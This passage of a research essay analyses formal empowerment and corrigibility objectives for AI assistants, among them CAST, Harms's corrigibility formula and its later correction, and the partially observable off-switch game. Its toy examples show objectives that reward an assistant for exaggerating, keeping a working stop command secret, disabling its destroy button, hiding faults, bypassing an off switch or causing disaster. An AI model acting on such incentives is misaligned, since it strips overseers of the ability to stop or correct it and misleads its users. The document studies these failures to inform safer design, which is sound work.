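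A developer could extend the penalty to beliefs about the wiring. The prediction score already has this form, since it equals mutual information minus the divergence, with a weight of 1. Subtracting the same divergence from power works less well, because a false belief may raise power through its effect on behaviour.

In the earlier example of two routes, putting more weight on the divergence penalty makes the assistant exaggerate less but never stops it completely. One route works 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the person chooses between them so unreliably that exaggerating the difference improves her choices. With a weight of 1 on the average divergence for the two routes, the assistant scores highest by claiming about 68% and 42%. With a weight of 10, it still misstates each figure by almost one percentage point. This is because the gain from a small exaggeration is proportional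 to its size, while the penalty is proportional to the square of its size.

The penalty can also discourage honest help if it applies only to beliefs that the assistant's own statements create. For example, suppose the assistant thinks an unlabelled panel is 90% likely to be straight and otherwise crossed. Telling the person this raises her power from −1 bit to 0.70 bits, but her new belief still differs from the truth by an average of 0.47 bits, because neither she nor the assistant knows the wiring for certain. If the penalty's weight is above about 3.6, the assistant scores higher by saying nothing. Applying the penalty to everything she believes about the panel removes this incentive, because complete ignorance is then penalised as a 1-bit error.

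Even a penalty with broad coverage and the right weight depends on the assistant's model of people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization* lists people's beliefs about one another among the parameters that faulty training could push towards convenient values. An assistant that overestimated how well people understood each other would calculate a smaller penalty and have less reason to tell them anything. It could also reduce the real divergence by changing what people do, for example by keeping two people apart so that neither needs to predict what the other will do.

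### Assuming the worst wiring

A worst-case measure asks less of the assistant's model of the person, because it needs only the list of wirings she has not ruled out and no probabilities for them. Engineers call a channel compound if they know only that it belongs to some set and that it stays the same throughout the transmission. Its capacity is

C = max over p(a) of min over w of I(A;S′)

where w ranges over the possible wirings. For a panel whose loose contact opens the wrong door at most one time in ten, this is 0.53 bits, the value at the highest error rate. Scarlett and colleagues show that when the set contains every average of its members, as this one does, a receiver can safely assume the worst channel. It will achieve at least the worst-case capacity whichever channel is real. A person who assumes a 10% error rate has an inference score of 0.53 bits if she is right and 0.85 if the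 contact turns out to be perfect.

A worst-case measure can give full credit even for options that nobody has explained. If the wiring is either straight or crossed, the compound capacity is 1 bit, because pressing each button half the time gives 1 bit under either wiring. The keypad with unknown codes has a compound capacity of 10 bits for the same reason.

Capacity is defined over an unlimited number of uses, so a person can learn the wiring from a few early presses with a negligible effect on the average rate. Scarlett and colleagues use the same pair of channels to show that a receiver with one fixed way of scoring each input against each output gets no information, while a receiver that adapts to the data reaches 1 bit. A person who gets only one press at an emergency exit cannot adapt in this way.

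Adding mixtures to the set removes the unearned credit. If straight and crossed wiring are both possible, the set now includes a panel that picks between them by coin flip at every press, which has a capacity of 0 bits. The people at the unlabelled panel and the unexplained keypad therefore both score 0. A label that lets the person at the panel rule out crossed wiring raises her score to 1 bit.

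A false label raises the measure just as much as a true one. The measure uses only the wirings she thinks possible, so the assistant can raise it by misleading her into ruling some out. If she thinks her panel may be straight or dead, she scores 0 bits, and an assistant that convinces her that a dead panel works raises her score to 1 bit. The commitments in *Model-Based Soft Maximization* also rely on a worst case, but they avoid this problem because they are binding, so any action the robot has ruled out cannot happen.

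For the panel, a developer could get a similar guarantee by always including the actual wiring in the set, whatever the person believes. A dead panel would then score 0 bits regardless of what the assistant said. On a crossed panel, a correct label would score 1 bit, while a false one would leave both wirings in the set and score 0, the same as if the assistant had said nothing.

This version still ignores degrees of belief. A person who is 99% sure that her panel is straight has not ruled out the alternative, so she scores 0 bits. The assistant is rewarded only once she rules it out completely, even if the evidence does not justify doing so. The assistant also never gains by warning her of a risk, because adding a possibility to the set can never raise the minimum. If it tells the owner of a working panel that this model sometimes fails, her score falls from 1 bit to 0. If her panel has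 already failed, the warning does not change her score.

Summing the worst case over time also rewards the assistant for hiding the exit. The person in the hub may think that the third action does nothing or that it leads to the quiet room. She could tell either result apart from the bell and the light, so each step scores 1.585 bits and hiding the exit again earns 15.85 bits over ten steps. If the assistant convinces her that the third action only rings the bell, the worst case leaves two distinguishable results, so each step scores 1 bit. The ten-step total of 10 bits is still more than six times what the assistant would get for telling her about the exit.

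## Control over the assistant itself

A person who can't stop or change her assistant can't correct anything else it gets wrong. AI researchers call an assistant corrigible if it lets people correct it, modify it and switch it off. The gap between perceived and actual control matters more here than at the panel, because she would need a working stop button if the assistant misled her about anything else.

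Suppose an assistant runs continuously and its user has one way to stop it. The outcome is whether the assistant stops.

| Stop control | Objective | Subjective | Can she stop the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button that works, as she knows | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
| A dead button that she thinks works | 0 bits | 1 bit | No |
| A spoken command that works but that nobody told her about | 1 bit | 0 bits | No |

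Subjective and objective empowerment both give full credit for a control that the user can't use. Subjective empowerment rewards the assistant as much for a dummy stop button as for a real one, as long as the user believes it works. People rarely stop an assistant just to check that they can. Objective empowerment rewards the assistant for obeying a real command but gives it no reason to tell the user the words.

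If the assistant adds up objective empowerment over time, it even has a reason to keep the stop command secret, as it did with the hidden exit. Suppose that at each step she can request one of seven tasks or stop the assistant. That gives her eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits of empowerment. Once the assistant has stopped, she can do only two things by herself, which gives 1 bit per step. If she wants it off and knows the command, she uses it at the first step, and the total over ten steps is 12 bits. If she doesn't know the command, the total is 30 bits. With no stop command, it would be 28.07 bits. The assistant therefore scores highest by having a working stop command and never mentioning it, and a test of whether the command works would not reveal the problem.

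### Corrigibility as the only goal

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose training AI models whose only goal is to empower a designated person, the principal, to guide, correct and control them. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had developed the idea, known as CAST, in a 2024 essay series. An AI with almost any other goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. It still has that reason if corrigibility is one of several goals. A model whose only goal is corrigibility would preserve itself only to keep empowering the principal, and would shut down when she asked.

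Several of the proposal's requirements concern what the principal knows. The model should explain its reasoning, uncertainties and possible flaws without being asked, and it should ask for guidance before doing anything irreversible. In one example, an assistant finds the refrigerator door open and closes it, because the principal can warm the food later but can't save it once it has spoiled. It then tells her, in case she had an urgent reason for leaving the door open. A stop command that the principal hasn't been told about would fail these requirements.

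The paper sets out a research plan and reports no experiments. Potham and Harms want to compare training methods, test whether corrigibility lasts as models grow from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and check that a model drops old instructions when the principal gives conflicting new ones. One of the training methods would use a mathematical measure of corrigibility as the reward.

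Harms had already attempted such a measure. He starts from a verbal definition, in which a corrigible agent empowers the principal to "freely" fix flaws in the agent's structure, thoughts and actions. He includes "freely" to exclude an agent that controls the principal, openly or in secret. If the agent decides what she believes, and therefore when she presses a stop button, she might not be in charge even though the button works. Harms compares a false belief to an obstacle in someone's path, and adds that true statements can also block a person by drawing her attention away from what she was trying to think about.

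He illustrates the difficulty with an AI that earns points for making paperclips, or 100 points for shutting down if someone has pressed its stop button. If paperclips are easy to make, it will encase the button in concrete. If they are hard to make, it will press the button itself or frighten someone into pressing it. MIRI researchers had tried in 2015 to make such an AI indifferent to whether anyone pressed the button. An indifferent AI has less reason to interfere with the button, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button or tell anyone about it.

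### Where her information enters Harms's measure

Harms measures how far the principal's values shape the world through her actions:

power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

The calculation draws two sets of values, v and v′, independently from a distribution that is fixed in advance and favours simple values. In the first term, the principal acts on v, while everything else in the world responds as if her values were v′, and v scores the outcome d. In the second term, she acts on v′ as well, and v still scores the outcome, d′. If the distribution followed her actual values, the AI could raise her measured power by making those values more random.

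His example is Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, and otherwise one of the other two foods, her power is about 31. If they always brought what she ordered, it would be about 57. If they ignored her orders and read her favourite from her body language, they would always bring pizza, but her power would be 0 because nothing would depend on what she did.

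The measure ranks the three stop controls correctly. Suppose she is equally likely to want the assistant stopped or running, and scores 1 if she gets her wish and −1 if she doesn't. Her power is 1 with the button she knows works, and 0 with either the dead button or the undisclosed command. If she had the controls backwards, her power would be −1.

The formula has no separate term for the human's information. Her information affects her power only by changing how likely she is to take each action given her values. The outcomes of those actions come from the AI's or the designer's best model of the world. As with Heitzig and Potham's measure, a lie therefore lowers her power only if it makes her act less effectively. If an assistant's stop button doesn't work but she could pull the plug, telling her about the fault would raise her power from 0 to 1.

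Harms adds a separate safeguard for her values:

corrigibility = (gain in power) × (similarity of values)

The gain is the difference between her power under the AI's policy and her power if the AI did nothing. Harms calls this empowerment, although it isn't a channel capacity. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and compares the values she would probably have in the two cases. It doesn't cover her beliefs, so convincing her that a dead button works doesn't reduce it. Teaching her the history of philosophy might reduce it, if that changed what she cared about, so Harms calls the term overly restrictive. He later agreed that it would also stop the AI from protecting her against manipulation by others, since her values have to stay close to what they would have been without the AI's help. Multiplying the gain by similarity also doesn't rule out manipulation by the AI altogether, because a policy that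 triples the gain and halves the similarity still scores 50% higher.

The formula does discourage one kind of manipulation. If pizza were the easiest food to provide, an AI might push Alice into ordering it regardless of what she wanted. Her orders would no longer depend on her values, so her power would fall to 0.

In a version of the shutdown problem with a single command, this AI behaves well. Even when it is almost certain that the principal wants it off, it waits for her command, because once off it couldn't respond to a different one. It helps her express what she wants and shuts down if she tells it to. Harms found this result less secure over many time steps. If the AI averages the score over her whole future, shutting down now deprives her later self of an obedient assistant, so the AI might refuse to do it.

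### The error in the formula

In 2025 Harms published a correction after finding that the subtracted term rewards disaster. The AI can compare the principal's values with the values her action reveals, then obey her when they differ and cause a disaster when they match. In the subtracted term, her action always comes from the same values that the rest of the world responds to, so the two always match and the disaster always happens. This makes the term a large negative number, and subtracting it raises the score.

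For example, suppose she scores 1 if the assistant does what she wants (stop or keep running), 0 if it does the opposite and −10 if there is a disaster. An obedient assistant gives her a measured power of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With the destructive assistant, the two draws of values coincide half the time, so the first term averages −4.5 and the second is −10, which gives a measured power of −4.5 + 10 = 5.5. In real use, her actions would usually reflect her values, so the disaster would be the normal outcome.

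Removing the second term removes this incentive and leaves the ranking of the three stop controls unchanged. But when her instructions were ambiguous, the AI would serve whatever most simple values have in common, which might mean accumulating resources until she clarified what she wanted. Harms recommends discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale. He still considers CAST a promising goal, and the error doesn't refute it, but the training method that needs a formula now lacks a sound one.

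Harms also withdrew some of his optimism about roughly corrigible models. Potham and Harms had suggested that such a model might help its principal to make it more corrigible. Harms now warns that a small improvement in behaviour may require a large change to the model, and that developers may fix the visible signs of a problem without fixing its cause.

### Pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham hope that an AI that increases people's power, measured by the goals they can attain, will be corrigible as a by-product. In their Proposition 10, a robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most parameter values, the robot enables the pause button and disables the destroy button.

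The result depends on several assumptions. There is one person, who has more power when the robot is active than when it is paused or destroyed. Each enabled button adds 1 bit to her power. At each step she pauses the robot with fixed probability p and destroys it with fixed probability q, whenever the buttons allow it. The robot knows these probabilities and fully maximizes its long-term score. She loses the robot's help temporarily if she pauses it and permanently if she destroys it, so the extra bit from enabling the destroy button seldom makes up for the risk.

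In their numerical case, her power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Unless q is negligible, the robot enables only the pause button if p is below about 1 in 11. The proof states these powers in bits, but its formulas fit numbers of attainable goals, which are not on a logarithmic scale. With the paper's own definition in bits, and with the product of its parameters ξ and η set to 1, enabling the pause button scores higher than disabling both if

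p < 1 / (γ(2^d − 1))

where d is the number of bits she loses while the robot is paused. If d is 1, the robot always prefers to enable the button. If d is 3, it does so only when she would pause it in less than 14% of steps, and if d is 10, in less than about 0.1%. The more she depends on the robot, the less willing it is to let her pause it. The limit for the destroy button is much stricter. With d at 3 and p at 5%, she would have to use it less than about once in 2,000 steps.

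The proposition doesn't account for what she knows. It assigns her a full bit for each enabled button, as if she understood it, and sets the chance of a press separately. If nobody told her about the buttons, p and q would both be 0, and by these equations the robot would do best to enable both buttons without telling her about them.

The general measure avoids this result because it predicts her behaviour separately for each goal. Someone who has never heard of the pause button can't attain the goal of pausing the robot, so the button adds nothing to her measured control until she learns about it. The robot has a reason to tell her, as long as she wouldn't press it too often. If she would press it more often than the limit, not telling her about a working button scores the same as disabling it.

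Her knowledge also affects how often she wants to pause the robot. Suppose d is 3 and she pauses it in 5% of steps, but would pause it in 20% if she knew about a fault in its work. Telling her would raise p above the limit, and the robot would then disable the button too. It scores higher if it leaves the button enabled and doesn't tell her about the fault.

This conclusion assumes that an active robot always gives her more power than a paused one. If the fault is serious enough that she would be better off with the robot paused, and the robot's model reflects this, telling her about it raises the robot's score. A robot that overestimates its usefulness has no such incentive, although it is the one she most needs to be able to stop. Heitzig and Potham list manipulating beliefs, refusing to be destroyed and sometimes refusing to be paused among the possible undesirable effects of their objective.

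Their robot would also sometimes question an order before obeying it. In their example, a person wants one of two tasks and makes a mistake 10% of the time, both when ordering and when confirming. With her discount factor γ at 0.99, one request for confirmation raises her discounted chance of getting the right task from 0.89 to 0.96, and a second request lowers it slightly. The calculation includes delay only as a discount, but after a stop command the robot may be doing damage while it waits for her to confirm.

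### When each side knows something different

An assistant may bypass its off switch even if it wants exactly what the user wants. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an assistant can take an action, shut itself down or wait for a person to approve the action or switch it off. The assistant loses nothing by waiting if the person is rational and knows everything relevant that it knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the person and the assistant each see only part of the situation. It keeps the other assumptions favourable: the two share the same payoffs, the person is rational, the game lasts one round, there is no penalty for asking her, and both know the rules.

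In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code for deleting them is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it has a payoff of 0.

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
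| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human learns nothing about the code from its waiting. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. In the best pair of policies, which averages 1.75, the assistant bypasses the switch and runs legacy code without asking. It waits only when the code is modern, so she can infer from a request for approval that the code is modern and make a better-informed decision.

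The policy with the higher payoff gives her less control. If the assistant always waits, her switch determines whether the code runs, so she always has 1 bit of objective empowerment. Under the higher-payoff policy, she has 1 bit for modern code and 0 bits for legacy code. An assistant maximizing objective empowerment over the switch would therefore always wait, despite the lower payoff. If it also told her which code it had, she would run the code only in the two cases where it works, for an average payoff of 2, and would keep control of the switch. But objective empowerment would give it no reason to tell her.

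Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without losing payoff. If it can communicate only part of what it has observed, then in some games adding one message to its vocabulary changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Giving the person more information can also make the assistant defer less, so deference is a poor test of whether the person is well informed. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking.

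If the person and the assistant understand each other's policies, more information never lowers the best payoff they can achieve. This guarantee fails if the person ignores what she could infer from the assistant's decision to wait. In some games, telling her more makes her choices fit less well with what the assistant knows, so an assistant acting in her interests may prefer to keep her less informed. These results concern optimal play in small, invented games, so they show that such incentives can exist, but not how often they would arise in practice.

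### Truthfulness as a separate objective

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives deference and honesty their own rewards instead of hoping that they follow from a single objective. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, with the weights in this order:

1. It waits for the person's approval.
2. It leaves the off switch as likely to work as before.
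3. It says only true things.
4. It avoids irreversible effects.
5. It does the task well.

The weights are far enough apart that, in the game, a gain on a lower score can't make up for a violation of a higher one. A lie, for instance, changes the truthfulness score from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by twice that score's weight, and the most it could gain on the two lower scores is less than that. This works only if the task score has an upper and a lower limit. Nayebi proves that, in a one-round version of the partially observable game, every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch alone and tells no lies. This holds whatever each side knows, and it doesn't require a fully rational person. In the file example, guaranteed deference would therefore reduce the payoff of an assistant that couldn't communicate from 1.75 to 1, because it would wait every time.

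A further result is that, on average, the person gains or at least doesn't lose. This holds if she is vigilant, meaning that she switches the assistant off whenever she expects its action to be worse than stopping, given what she has seen and heard. Shutting down at the start must also be harmless on average. A vigilant person may still be poorly informed, so she may approve actions she would have stopped if she had known more.

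The truthfulness score covers only what the assistant says, so an assistant that says nothing gets the maximum score, even when the stop button is broken or a command is undisclosed. The statement "I have tested the stop button" also counts as truthful, even if the button failed the test. The switch score doesn't penalize silence or misleading statements either, because neither changes the switch. It penalizes any change in the probability that the switch works, so it would penalize repairing a broken button as much as breaking a working one. The one-round game has no repair action, so this problem doesn't arise in the theorem.

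An honest guess also has a lower expected truthfulness score than silence. If the assistant is 99% sure that the button is dead and says so, its expected score is 0.98, compared with 1 for saying nothing. It can avoid this risk by reporting its own observation, such as that its sensor detects no current, but it has a reason to do so only if the human's knowing this raises a lower-ranked score. In the file example, the task score provides that reason, because naming the code raises the payoff from 1 to 2. An assistant whose task score falls when someone stops it scores higher by staying silent about a fault.

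Relying on a human-empowerment objective to make the assistant honest leaves different gaps. The table compares the two approaches in cases where what the assistant says or leaves unsaid affects whether the human can stop it.

| What the assistant does | Goal-based power | Separate truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a dead stop button works | Lower, if she could have pulled the plug | Penalized |
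| Says nothing about the dead button | Lower, if she could have pulled the plug | Full marks |
| Keeps a working stop command secret | Lower now, but may pay over time | Full marks |
| Exaggerates a fault so that she stops it in time | Higher | Penalized |

A developer could combine them by replacing Nayebi's task score with Heitzig and Potham's measure. Their revised measure of one person's power stays between 0 and the logarithm of the number of possible goals, so for a single step it meets the theorem's limits. The truthfulness score would then rule out the exaggeration, and the assistant would use the power score to choose which true things to say. It would tell her about the dead button if she could do something about it. But if the developer extended the power score over many steps, the assistant would still keep the stop command secret whenever it expected her to use it too often.

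Nayebi extends the guarantees to several steps and to scores that a model has learned imperfectly. The limit on the probability of failure grows with the size of the errors in those scores, so developers still have to train an accurate truthfulness score. If they train it on people's judgments of what is true, it will be least reliable where those people can't check the answer, such as whether a stop button that nobody has ever pressed works.
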